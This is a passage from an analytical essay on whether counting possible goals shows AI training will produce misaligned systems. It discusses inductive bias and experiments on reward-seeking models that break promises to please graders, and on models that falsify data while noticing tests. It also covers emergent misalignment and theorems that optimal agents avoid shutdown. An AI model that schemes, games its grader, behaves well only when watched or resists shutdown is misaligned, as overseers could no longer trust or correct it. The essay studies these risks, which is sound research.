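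The problem remains for AI even though computers have only finitely many states. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* confirms that indifference over a finite list gives the same probabilities when the items are renamed. But the probabilities can change when the items are regrouped. Norton illustrates this with thirteen squares arranged in a diamond, in rows of one, three, five, three and one. If the five rows have equal chances, the single squares at the top and bottom get 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But the diamond looks the same from the side, and equal chances for the five columns would give the middle one 1/5.

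Goals are hard to list because one goal can be divided into many. "Make as many paperclips as possible" can count as one goal, or as a thousand if each shade of paperclip counts separately. Acceptable goals can be divided in the same way, since a good future might contain more music or more mountains. The ratio of acceptable to unacceptable goals therefore depends on how finely someone divides each kind.

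In the earlier case, human values have twenty features and losing any one ruins the future. If every combination of features is equally likely, the probability that an AI has all twenty is 1 in 1,048,576. If instead every number of features from zero to twenty is equally likely, the probability is 1 in 21, almost 50,000 times as high. If AIs are divided only into acceptable and unacceptable, and the two are equally likely, it is 1 in 2. The last division is obviously rigged, but it is unclear which of the other two better expresses ignorance.

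Giving every combination the same chance implies a good deal of confidence about how many of the features the AI has. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the general point that giving every sequence an equal chance means strongly expecting the proportion to be near one half. In the example, equal chances imply a 96% chance that the AI has between six and fourteen of the features.

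Assigning equal chances to every combination also makes it impossible to learn from experience. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which the first 100 turn out to be black. If each raven is black or white and every colouring is equally likely, the chance that the rest are all black is 1 in 2^900, the same as before anyone looked at the first 100. Similarly, suppose careful tests show that an AI has nineteen of the twenty features. If every combination is equally likely, the chance that it has the last one is still 1/2. If every number of features is equally likely instead, the chance is 20/21, or about 95%.

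Which figure is more accurate depends on whether training that gives an AI nineteen of these features also tends to give it the twentieth. We can't learn that from a list of combinations.

### Weighting by simplicity

If equal chances for every goal make no sense, perhaps simpler goals should get more weight. The best-known way to do this comes from a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains how it works. Choose a universal machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and write programs for it as strings of zeros and ones. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of an output is the sum over all the shortest programs that produce it, meaning those from which nobody could cut the end without losing the output:

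weight of *x* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over such programs *p* for *x*

Weights of this kind never add up to more than 1, even over an infinite list.

This prior still depends on a count. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a defender of counting arguments wrote that the simplicity argument and the counting argument are two aspects of the same argument. In a memory of 30 bits, a goal that takes 10 bits to write down leaves 20 bits free, so 2^20 settings of the memory contain it. A goal that takes 25 bits leaves 5 free, so 2^5 settings contain it. A uniform draw over settings therefore picks the simpler goal 32,768 times as often. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the general version, in which indifference over the programs of a universal machine leads to Solomonoff's prior. Weighting goals by simplicity therefore applies indifference to programs instead of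 goals.

Pessimists can use this measure. If the shortest description of an acceptable goal is 50 bits longer than that of some pointless one, the acceptable goal's shortest program gets 2^50 times less weight. But a description's length depends on the language. Neth illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler only because English has a basic word for green. Similarly, some universal machines need a longer program to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros and then ones.

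The weights from two universal machines can differ only by a limited factor, because either machine can run the other's programs if each program begins with an interpreter, which is code that translates between the machines. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, the factor is at most 2^*c*. But even a tiny interpreter of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30, which is larger than most of the ratios that people hope to get from counting goals.

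In a language whose basic terms come from physics, "as much diamond as possible" is short and "what these people would want" is enormously long. Adding a basic term for people's wishes makes the second goal short as well. A model trained on human writing probably has something like that term, since it has to predict what people write about their wishes. This could make an acceptable goal much easier to specify than it would be in physical terms. But training would not necessarily give the model that goal, and might instead give it another goal with a short description.

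Supporters of Solomonoff's approach reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because all such priors come to agree as data accumulate. Neth answers that no computer can calculate these priors exactly, and that computable approximations do not always come to agree. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, a computer can generate a binary sequence in which the next digit is always one that the method considers no more likely than the other, so the method never learns to predict the sequence. Every usable method therefore rests on assumptions that suit some worlds and not others. In any case, agreement in the long run is little help in choosing a prior for the goals of the first AGI.

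Belrose and Pope raise a further difficulty. An efficient language gives likely things short descriptions. If a "simple" goal is one with a short description in an efficient language, then calling a goal simple only says that it is likely, and gives no reason to think so. If "simple" means something else, somebody has to show that training favours simplicity in that sense.

### Counting at the right level

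Huemer proposes a different restriction, the Explanatory Priority Proviso. It says that we should assign equal chances to the possibilities at the most explanatorily basic level, where a cause is more basic than its effect and the parts of a thing are more basic than the whole. In one of his examples, somebody draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour determines the state of the lamp, so Huemer applies indifference to the three possible colours. This makes the chance that the lamp is on 1/3, rather than the 1/2 he would get by applying indifference to the lamp's two states.

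The proviso also settles some cases where two quantities seem equally natural. Sue drives 100 miles and takes between one and two hours. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if equal intervals of time are equally likely, but 2/3 if equal intervals of speed are equally likely. Huemer picks 2/3 because Sue's speed caused how long the trip took.

In the example closest to AI, an artificial brain is in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Counting the three kinds of feeling gives a 1/3 chance that the brain is in pain, while counting the physical states gives 2.5%. Huemer considers the second figure correct because the physical state determines the feeling. By the same reasoning, anyone who applies the principle of indifference to an AI should count the states of its network, or whatever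 produced them, rather than its goals.

Smithson shows in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that the proviso doesn't help us choose between two ways of dividing the same level, such as listing all 52 cards or dividing them into the three of clubs and everything else. Smithson tries adding a requirement of symmetry, which handles the cards but not the most basic questions, such as what kinds of natural law there could be. Huemer accepts that some cases may have no determinate answer, and that people often don't know what the most basic level is.

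Networks raise the same problem. Computers usually store a network's numbers in a format that has many more possible values near zero than far from it, so giving every stored value an equal chance does not give equal intervals an equal chance. However, nobody needs indifference to choose between these options, because a program draws the network's starting numbers at random from a distribution that the developers specify. The relevant proportion is the share of training runs from such starting points that would end in an acceptable system. Because training changes the numbers, that proportion may differ greatly from the share of all possible networks that are acceptable.

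### Are goals basic?

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proviso, but they think that many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. The proviso would allow a count of goals if an AI's goal explained its behaviour and nothing more basic explained the goal. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are like this goal realism. It fits a picture that Carlsmith described in his report on scheming, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that an AI learns many habits that different situations set off, and that talk of its goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour.

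One reason they give is that a fully separate engine would use a lot of resources, because it would have to keep information that is useless for the present goal but might be useful for another. Another is that even a system with an explicit objective need not behave as though it wanted to achieve that objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans, and a second network picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the planner to find one that exploits the second network's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to choose a plan to blackmail the administrators.

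Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since natural selection can't distinguish the two where nearly all the dots are flies. They answer that there is no precise fact of the matter. Selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, and they think the same is true of training an AI.

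This is a good reason not to treat a list of possible goals as a list of equally likely outcomes, but it doesn't remove the worry. A frog that snaps at anything small and dark will also snap at a lead pellet, while one that detects flies more precisely won't. Whether or not either frog has a goal, somebody who plans to throw pellets needs to know which frog they have. For an AGI, the equivalent of the pellet might be its first real chance to take control. Belrose and Pope admit that it is a major open question which habits would prevail in unfamiliar situations. A property can also be real without being basic. Huemer's brain, for example, is either in pain or not, even though its physical state determines which.

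So goal reductionism moves the question from goals to behaviour in new situations. Belrose and Pope reply that a similar count of behaviours would falsely imply that neural networks never generalise beyond their training data. They conclude that scheming is very unlikely to emerge spontaneously, with a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. The objection to indifference falls far short of supporting that figure, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes one reason to expect it. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, so it depends on the evidence they sketch.

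### What is left of the count

A defender of counting, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, agreed that the argument always needs a measure but claimed that its conclusion holds for every measure that seems reasonable. In the example with twenty features, the chance of an acceptable AI was small both when every combination was equally likely and when every number of features was. It reached 1/2 only when the possibilities were divided into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and the two categories were treated as equally likely. Dividing goals in the same way would give a 1/2 chance that an AGI will devote itself to covering the Moon with statues of cats. Nobody believes that, and a bare list of goals gives no more reason to favour human welfare than statues. Any measure that makes acceptable goals common seems to need information about humans built into it.

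This is plausible for the measures people have actually proposed. It is less secure for almost all measures, because "almost all" is another count. Shackel considers whether someone who doesn't know which measure to use could give every measure an equal chance and take the average. He finds that this requires a measure over measures, and since there are many of these too, the paradox recurs.

Another objection comes from biology. Legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution kept animals that could move about. Anybody who went by a count of possible DNA sequences would expect intelligent animals to have no legs. Of all the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs, and most might well produce shapeless lumps of nervous tissue. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist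 argument with the same flaw. Creationists count the possible proteins or body shapes, point out that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found the ones that do.

The example of legs shows that selection can routinely produce something extremely rare among the possibilities, but it doesn't show that training will routinely produce acceptable goals. Legs help an animal survive, and evolution selects for survival. Training selects for high scores, and an AI might get those without caring about people at all. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

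The objection that possibilities can always be divided up another way applies only to estimates that use a count as a substitute for knowledge of how things work. A defender of counting may complain that the objection would defeat all reasoning about new situations, but people often predict unprecedented events without counting anything. If astronomers saw an object the size of the Moon heading for a planet that nothing had ever hit, they could say with confidence what would happen, because they know how gravity and collisions work. The objection also doesn't imply that people should refuse to give a probability.

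A count can still be weak evidence. A small target is harder to hit by accident, so if nothing in training aims at acceptable goals, we should expect to miss them. The count becomes less informative the more the real process differs from a blind draw. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that training is close to a blind draw in which one goal in a million is acceptable. They give the other 10% to the possibility that training favours acceptable goals strongly enough to produce one half the time. Then

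P(acceptable) = 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

Almost all of the 5% comes from the second possibility. If only one goal in a trillion were acceptable, the answer would still be 5%. To get down to one chance in a thousand, this person would have to cut the 10% to about 0.2%. They may have good reasons to do that, but those would have to come from what is known about training, because assuming that acceptable goals are even rarer would hardly change the result.

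## How far does training narrow the range of goals?

An untrained neural network is the closest thing in current AI to a mind drawn at random, and Gyges points out that it produces either nothing or white noise. Developers train the network, test the result and decide whether to release it, train it further or abandon it. Because developers select AI systems in this way, any estimate of what goals those systems will have must account for both the number of possible goals and the strength of the selection.

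The odds form of Bayes' rule does this in one line. Suppose there are a million unacceptable goals for every acceptable one, and set aside the objections to the principle of indifference, so that the prior odds of an acceptable goal are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that training and testing together are ten million times as likely to let through a given acceptable goal as a given unacceptable one. Then

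odds of an acceptable goal = prior odds × selection factor = (1 / 1,000,000) × 10,000,000 = 10

That is 10 to 1 in favour, or about 91%. Other factors give very different answers from the same count:

| Selection factor | Odds of an acceptable goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

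Nobody has measured this factor for any AI system. A factor of ten million takes only about 23 halvings, and a training run has far more steps than that.

Scores and tests can do only part of the narrowing, because they can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. If one unacceptable goal in a thousand leads to flawless behaviour in every test, the tests can't narrow the range of unacceptable goals by a factor of more than 1,000. Any further narrowing has to come from inductive bias, and most of the dispute is about how strong that bias is and which goals it favours.

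### Cutting down a large space

In 2023 the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis put the existential risk from AI at about 30% and explained why the figure was not above 99%. Anthis agreed that the space of possible goals is extremely large and contains many catastrophic ones, but argued that people often narrow spaces of this size without much trouble. Binary search, for example, halves a list with every question, so twenty questions are enough to find one entry in a million.

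Anthis also imagined somebody building a chemistry lab to make a baking soda volcano. Most labs that can make the volcano can also make nerve gas, but this isn't very worrying if the builder buys only everyday materials such as baking soda and vinegar. The AI equivalent would be to train a model on human language, which encourages goals like the ones people express, and then to keep later training from moving the model far from that starting point.

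Anthis admitted that we know much more about which chemicals turn into which others than about which ingredients produce which AGI. Binary search has a similar weakness, because someone must correctly identify the half containing the target at every step. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36%. Anthis still thought that companies were stumbling into goal space, and that a fast takeoff might leave them only one attempt.

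Gyges argues that the search is likely to be easier than the size of the space suggests, because most things that work are similar to other things that work. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike. Assembling either from scratch by chance would be hopeless, but modifying one to get the other is fairly easy. Developers likewise start from human data and existing models, and they can study those models before taking the next step.

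A count that leaves out this structure can seem to rule out almost anything. Gyges gives the example of a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence. They calculated that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges replies that nearly all of those are nonsense that no algorithm would ever produce, and that the same reasoning would imply that a phone's autocorrect is impossible.

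This is a good answer to the simple counting argument. But Gyges accepts that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken, or how well they understand the systems they already have. The scenarios that worry pessimists mostly involve such a step, from systems people can correct to systems they can't.

### A larger target

The prior odds are also open to dispute, because they depend on what counts as a good outcome. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal points out that to avoid causing an existential catastrophe, an AI needs only to share enough of our values that it doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone.

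This can change the arithmetic a great deal. In the earlier example, human values had twenty features and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations was acceptable. If survival requires at least fifteen of the twenty, 21,700 combinations are acceptable, or about one in 48, and selection has to favor them by a factor of only 47 to make the odds even. If survival requires three particular features and the rest don't matter, one combination in eight is acceptable and the factor falls to seven.

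Humans are titotal's evidence that the target is large. Evolution has produced billions of general intelligences without any safety research, and titotal says that a human given godlike power would not rip the planet apart in pursuit of one fixed goal. This is some evidence, but humans are a narrow sample of possible minds, with similar brains and a shared history. Nobody has ever had that kind of power either, and the people who came closest to it have a mixed record at best.

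Yudkowsky and Soares would add that an AI with a slight concern for people might satisfy it in a way that leaves no one free. If they are right, the few features that survival requires are hard to get.

### The count that predicted overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope make the best-known case that training's bias can be enormous. They apply the structure of the argument about schemers to overfitting, which we can check. A network that overfits only has to get its training examples right and can do almost anything elsewhere, while one that generalises must also get problems it has never seen right, so it has to follow a fairly specific rule. By this reasoning, there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

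They work out the numbers for an experiment by Ethan Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs, and a sum can take 19,999 different values. A function that assigns one of these values to every pair is therefore one of

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

possible functions. The network trained on 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right is

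19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The training examples therefore reduce the number of possible functions by a factor of about 10^4,267, but the number remaining still has more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of these functions can add. The proportion that get even half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's mathematical software to compute. Yet the networks did generalise to problems outside the training set.

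Picking out one function takes about 1.4 billion bits of information, and the 992 examples supply about 14,000, so nearly all of the narrowing came from inductive bias. In the formula *w* / (*w* + 1,023), *w* stood for how much more likely training is to find the acceptable solution than each of its rivals. The equivalent of *w* for addition must be astronomically large.

Belrose and Pope add that the counting argument wrongly implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad. In practice, wider networks generalise at least as well as narrow ones, and usually better, as long as developers scale the training settings to match.

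Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, though ordinary training doesn't find them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" networks, which meant changing the training score to reward a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks got almost all of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. They were usually quite close to the networks that ordinary training finds, meaning that their internal numbers were similar. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby poisoned networks stayed below 53%, where guessing would get 50%.

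Some defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network's numbers instead of functions. More settings produce a simpler function than a complex one, just as more settings of the 30-bit memory produced a simpler goal, so counting settings would lead us to expect networks to generalise. On this view, the parody refutes only a count that gives every function the same weight, and settings that produce acceptable goals might still be rare.

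It might, but then someone has to show that they are rare under the network's actual bias. Another commenter asked why image recognition and speech synthesis work if many things perform well in training and so, as the slogan goes, you don't get what you train for. They work because training usually generalises in the way developers want. An argument that predicts otherwise proves too much, even if its conclusion about superintelligence turns out to be true for other reasons.

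### Is a schemer like a network that overfits?

Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope were criticising, replied that training's success at avoiding overfitting does not show that it disfavours schemers. He extended the example of Bob and the restaurants. If Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf, then counting venues would have wrongly suggested the cinema. That doesn't give us reason to doubt that he ate at one of the city's thousand Chinese restaurants on Saturday. Learning that he had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants would be a reason for doubt, because it is evidence about his taste in food.

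To apply the lesson to scheming, an optimist must name a property that training favours and that generalising networks have but schemers lack. Carlsmith considered a few candidates. Training might favour models that behave the same way on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but this wouldn't rule out a schemer, which pursues its own goal on both. Training might also favour simplicity, but this could help schemers, since almost any goal can lead to scheming, including very simple ones. Carlsmith thinks this simplicity argument for scheming is weak, and that the extra thinking a schemer has to do counts more heavily against scheming.

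Carlsmith is right about the gap, and it is wider than his golf example suggests. Overfitting shows up as wrong answers on new problems. A competent schemer would get new problems right as long as it thought that doing so served its goals, so we should expect a high score on fresh examples from a schemer and an honest model alike. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of one in the odds formula, so it doesn't change the odds. The addition networks show that inductive bias can be overwhelming, but not which goals it favours.

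Belrose and Pope offer some evidence that training tends not to produce schemers, meaning systems that secretly pursue some other aim. They describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of if-then reasoning in scheming hard to build. They say that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. They also point out that the part of the brain that handles language learns from data too, and it doesn't secretly pursue some other aim.

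This is the right kind of evidence, but they only sketch it, and newer systems weaken some of it. Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so network depth no longer limits how many steps they can take. Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about training's biases would quickly outweigh anything a count provides. Since 2024, researchers have collected more of this evidence by studying what trained models have learned.

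### Moving the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers intended. The standard example is the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Pessimists often cite this result, but they less often mention that Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained the agent, fixed the problem by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels.

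With the fix, the agent learned to go to the coin, even though astronomically many other rules, some of them bizarre, would also have fit both the ordinary levels and the few altered ones. This repeats the addition result with something resembling a goal, and it suggests that a small amount of well-chosen training can supply a large selection factor. But the researchers knew which two goals they wanted to tell apart, and could build levels in which those goals led to different scores.

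For one kind of unintended goal, this may be impossible. A reward-seeker is a model that works out what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and acts on that. It behaves the same as a model with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, and it scores higher whenever the grader makes a mistake. New training tasks also come with graders, so adding more tasks doesn't separate the two models the way moving the coin did.

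In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish by breaking an explicit promise it had made.

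| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also averaged results from 14 coding evaluations in which the conflict was over harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences again grew over the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the influence of either changed much less. In a separate test of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, versions that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the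 grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

The result supports the pessimists' premise that goals developers don't want can survive training, and it shows that more training can make matters worse. It fits the counting argument less well. If training did little to narrow the range of goals, different models should end up with many different strange goals. Reward-seeking is one particular goal, and people had predicted it years earlier by thinking about how training works, without counting possible goals.

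The experiment also used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, and its measure can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, which wants reward as a means to something else. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One null result from a small project is weak evidence, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on the amount and kind of training.

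### Which traits does reinforcement learning spread?

Whether reward-seeking takes hold may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader will reward is reinforced everywhere, so more diverse training gives reward-seeking more chances to spread. In the model, reward-seeking can take hold even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it takes hold and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

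Varying the levels taught the CoinRun agent the right goal, but in a model that can think about its grader, variety may favour reward-seeking instead. It would also favour many good things. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, also carries over well from one environment to another.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a formal way to split the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. They checked the method on several training set-ups. In effect, they are trying to replace the single selection factor, which everyone has had to guess, with quantities that researchers can observe during training.

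*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an equation of this sort, borrowed from population genetics. Let π be the fraction of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, and *g* the average advantage in reward that the behaviour brings. If *L* is the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour and κη a constant that describes how fast the model learns, then

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π)

Here the speed of change depends on how common the behaviour already is, whereas in Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. The term π(1 − π) is 1/4 when half of the attempts show the behaviour, and about one in a million when one attempt in a million does. With the same advantage in reward, the log odds of the common behaviour therefore grow about 250,000 times as fast as those of the rare one, so reinforcement learning can hardly select a behaviour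 that a model almost never tries.

The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and a language model starts by imitating human writing. The Beam report compares predictions with results over 318 training runs. It finds that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during training. Predictions of these changes were more accurate when they also accounted for which behaviours the reward favoured.

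This mostly eases the worry that a model's goals will be a random draw from the space of goals, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a bizarre aim that never shows in the model's behaviour. The same equation is less reassuring about aims that are already common. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two main versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, which is often enough for further training to reinforce that reasoning.

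Training can produce very different models when nothing outside the model fixes the reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small language model score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it on those scores. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions, and every run ended up somewhat different. One model turned into a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another wrote hyphenated word salad. This was a toy project, but it is the closest of these experiments to the pessimists' picture. The results varied because the reward wasn't designed to encourage anything in particular, whereas commercial developers do train for particular behavior, although they may not get what they intend.

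### Traits that travel together

In the example with twenty features, each feature was separate, so an AI could have nineteen and lack the last. Experiments on fine-tuning, in which researchers give a finished model extra training, suggest that real traits occur in groups.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character that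 would write insecure code without telling the user.

A common explanation in later research is that a language model has already learned to imitate many characters, good and bad, and that narrow training can make one of them dominant everywhere. If so, training in good behaviour should also spread to other domains, and researchers at OpenAI reported in 2026 that it does. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, and the model improved on dozens of benchmarks of good behaviour, including in domains that the training had not covered. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

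Both results count against giving every combination of features the same chance. If good traits tend to arrive together, a model that has nineteen of the twenty is quite likely to have the last one too, and the target is easier to hit than the count suggests. The good traits may also be easier to lose, because a few thousand bad examples were enough to turn a well-behaved model into one that talked about enslaving people. Emergent misalignment therefore gives pessimists good evidence that training can go wrong in unexpected ways, but rather poor evidence that it produces goals at random, since the models became a very recognisable type of villain.

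It is unclear how long these traits will keep occurring together in models. They presumably do so because models learn from human writing, in which people who help strangers seldom also plot against them. As developers do more reinforcement learning on hard tasks, a model's behaviour may depend less on the characters it learned from that writing and more on whatever earns reward.

### Tests that the model notices

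Recent models look much better behaved than their predecessors. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's summary of its tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Taken at face value, this is a large improvement, and optimists would expect it to continue.

But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and only three days of testing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved less and remarked on testing more. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the evaluators who would be reading its private reasoning.

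Astra's stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement. If Astra had Sol's tendencies but behaved well in the half of the runs where it mentioned a test, it would still have falsified labels in about 18% of all runs, a hundred times the actual rate. Either Astra is less inclined to falsify data, or it often recognises a test without saying so. Both explanations fit the rate of misbehaviour in the test, but they have opposite implications for how Astra would behave when nobody is checking.

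This problem is likely to get worse as systems become more capable, because they will be better at recognising tests. It also limits what even a perfect record could show. None of the models in these experiments could have taken control from humans, so their training scores never depended on whether they would.

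## Would most goals lead an AI to take power from humans?

An unintended goal is catastrophic only if the AI pursues it in a way that kills people or takes away their control. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the usual reason for expecting this, and several researchers have tried to formalize it mathematically since about 2015.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021), which uses a standard model from reinforcement learning. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, either for certain or with some probability. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it visits the state.

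A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient, and in the limit only its average reward per step matters. An optimal agent acts to get the highest expected total of discounted rewards, which is called the optimal value of its starting state.

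Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw a reward function at random, work out the optimal value of the state under that function, and average over all the draws:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [optimal value of *s* − reward at *s*]

The definition subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

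These figures depend on the distribution from which the reward functions are drawn. If every function drawn gave the highest reward to shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

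They then prove that most reward functions favour an action that leaves more options open. More exactly, suppose that the options after action A include a copy of the options after action B, which means that relabelling some states turns B's options into some of A's. Take any reward function that makes B the better action. Swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts makes A better instead. Different functions give different results after the swap, so for every shuffled version that favours B there is at least one that favours A. (The proof also requires that the agent can't reach either set of states by some third action.)

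An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever. If staying on would let an agent settle in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is better under most reward functions, at least for one that maximises its average reward. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who survives can go on to thousands of other states and loops. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

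### One shutdown state among *n*

Imagine an agent in a hallway with three doors. One leads to shutdown and the others to rooms A and B, and the agent must stay wherever it goes. The three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible reward functions:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
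| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Shutdown is best in two cases out of six. With *n* doors and *n* different rewards, there are *n*! ways to assign the rewards. If the highest one goes to shutdown, there are (*n* − 1)! ways to assign the others, so the share of reward functions that favour shutdown is

(*n* − 1)! / *n*! = 1/*n*

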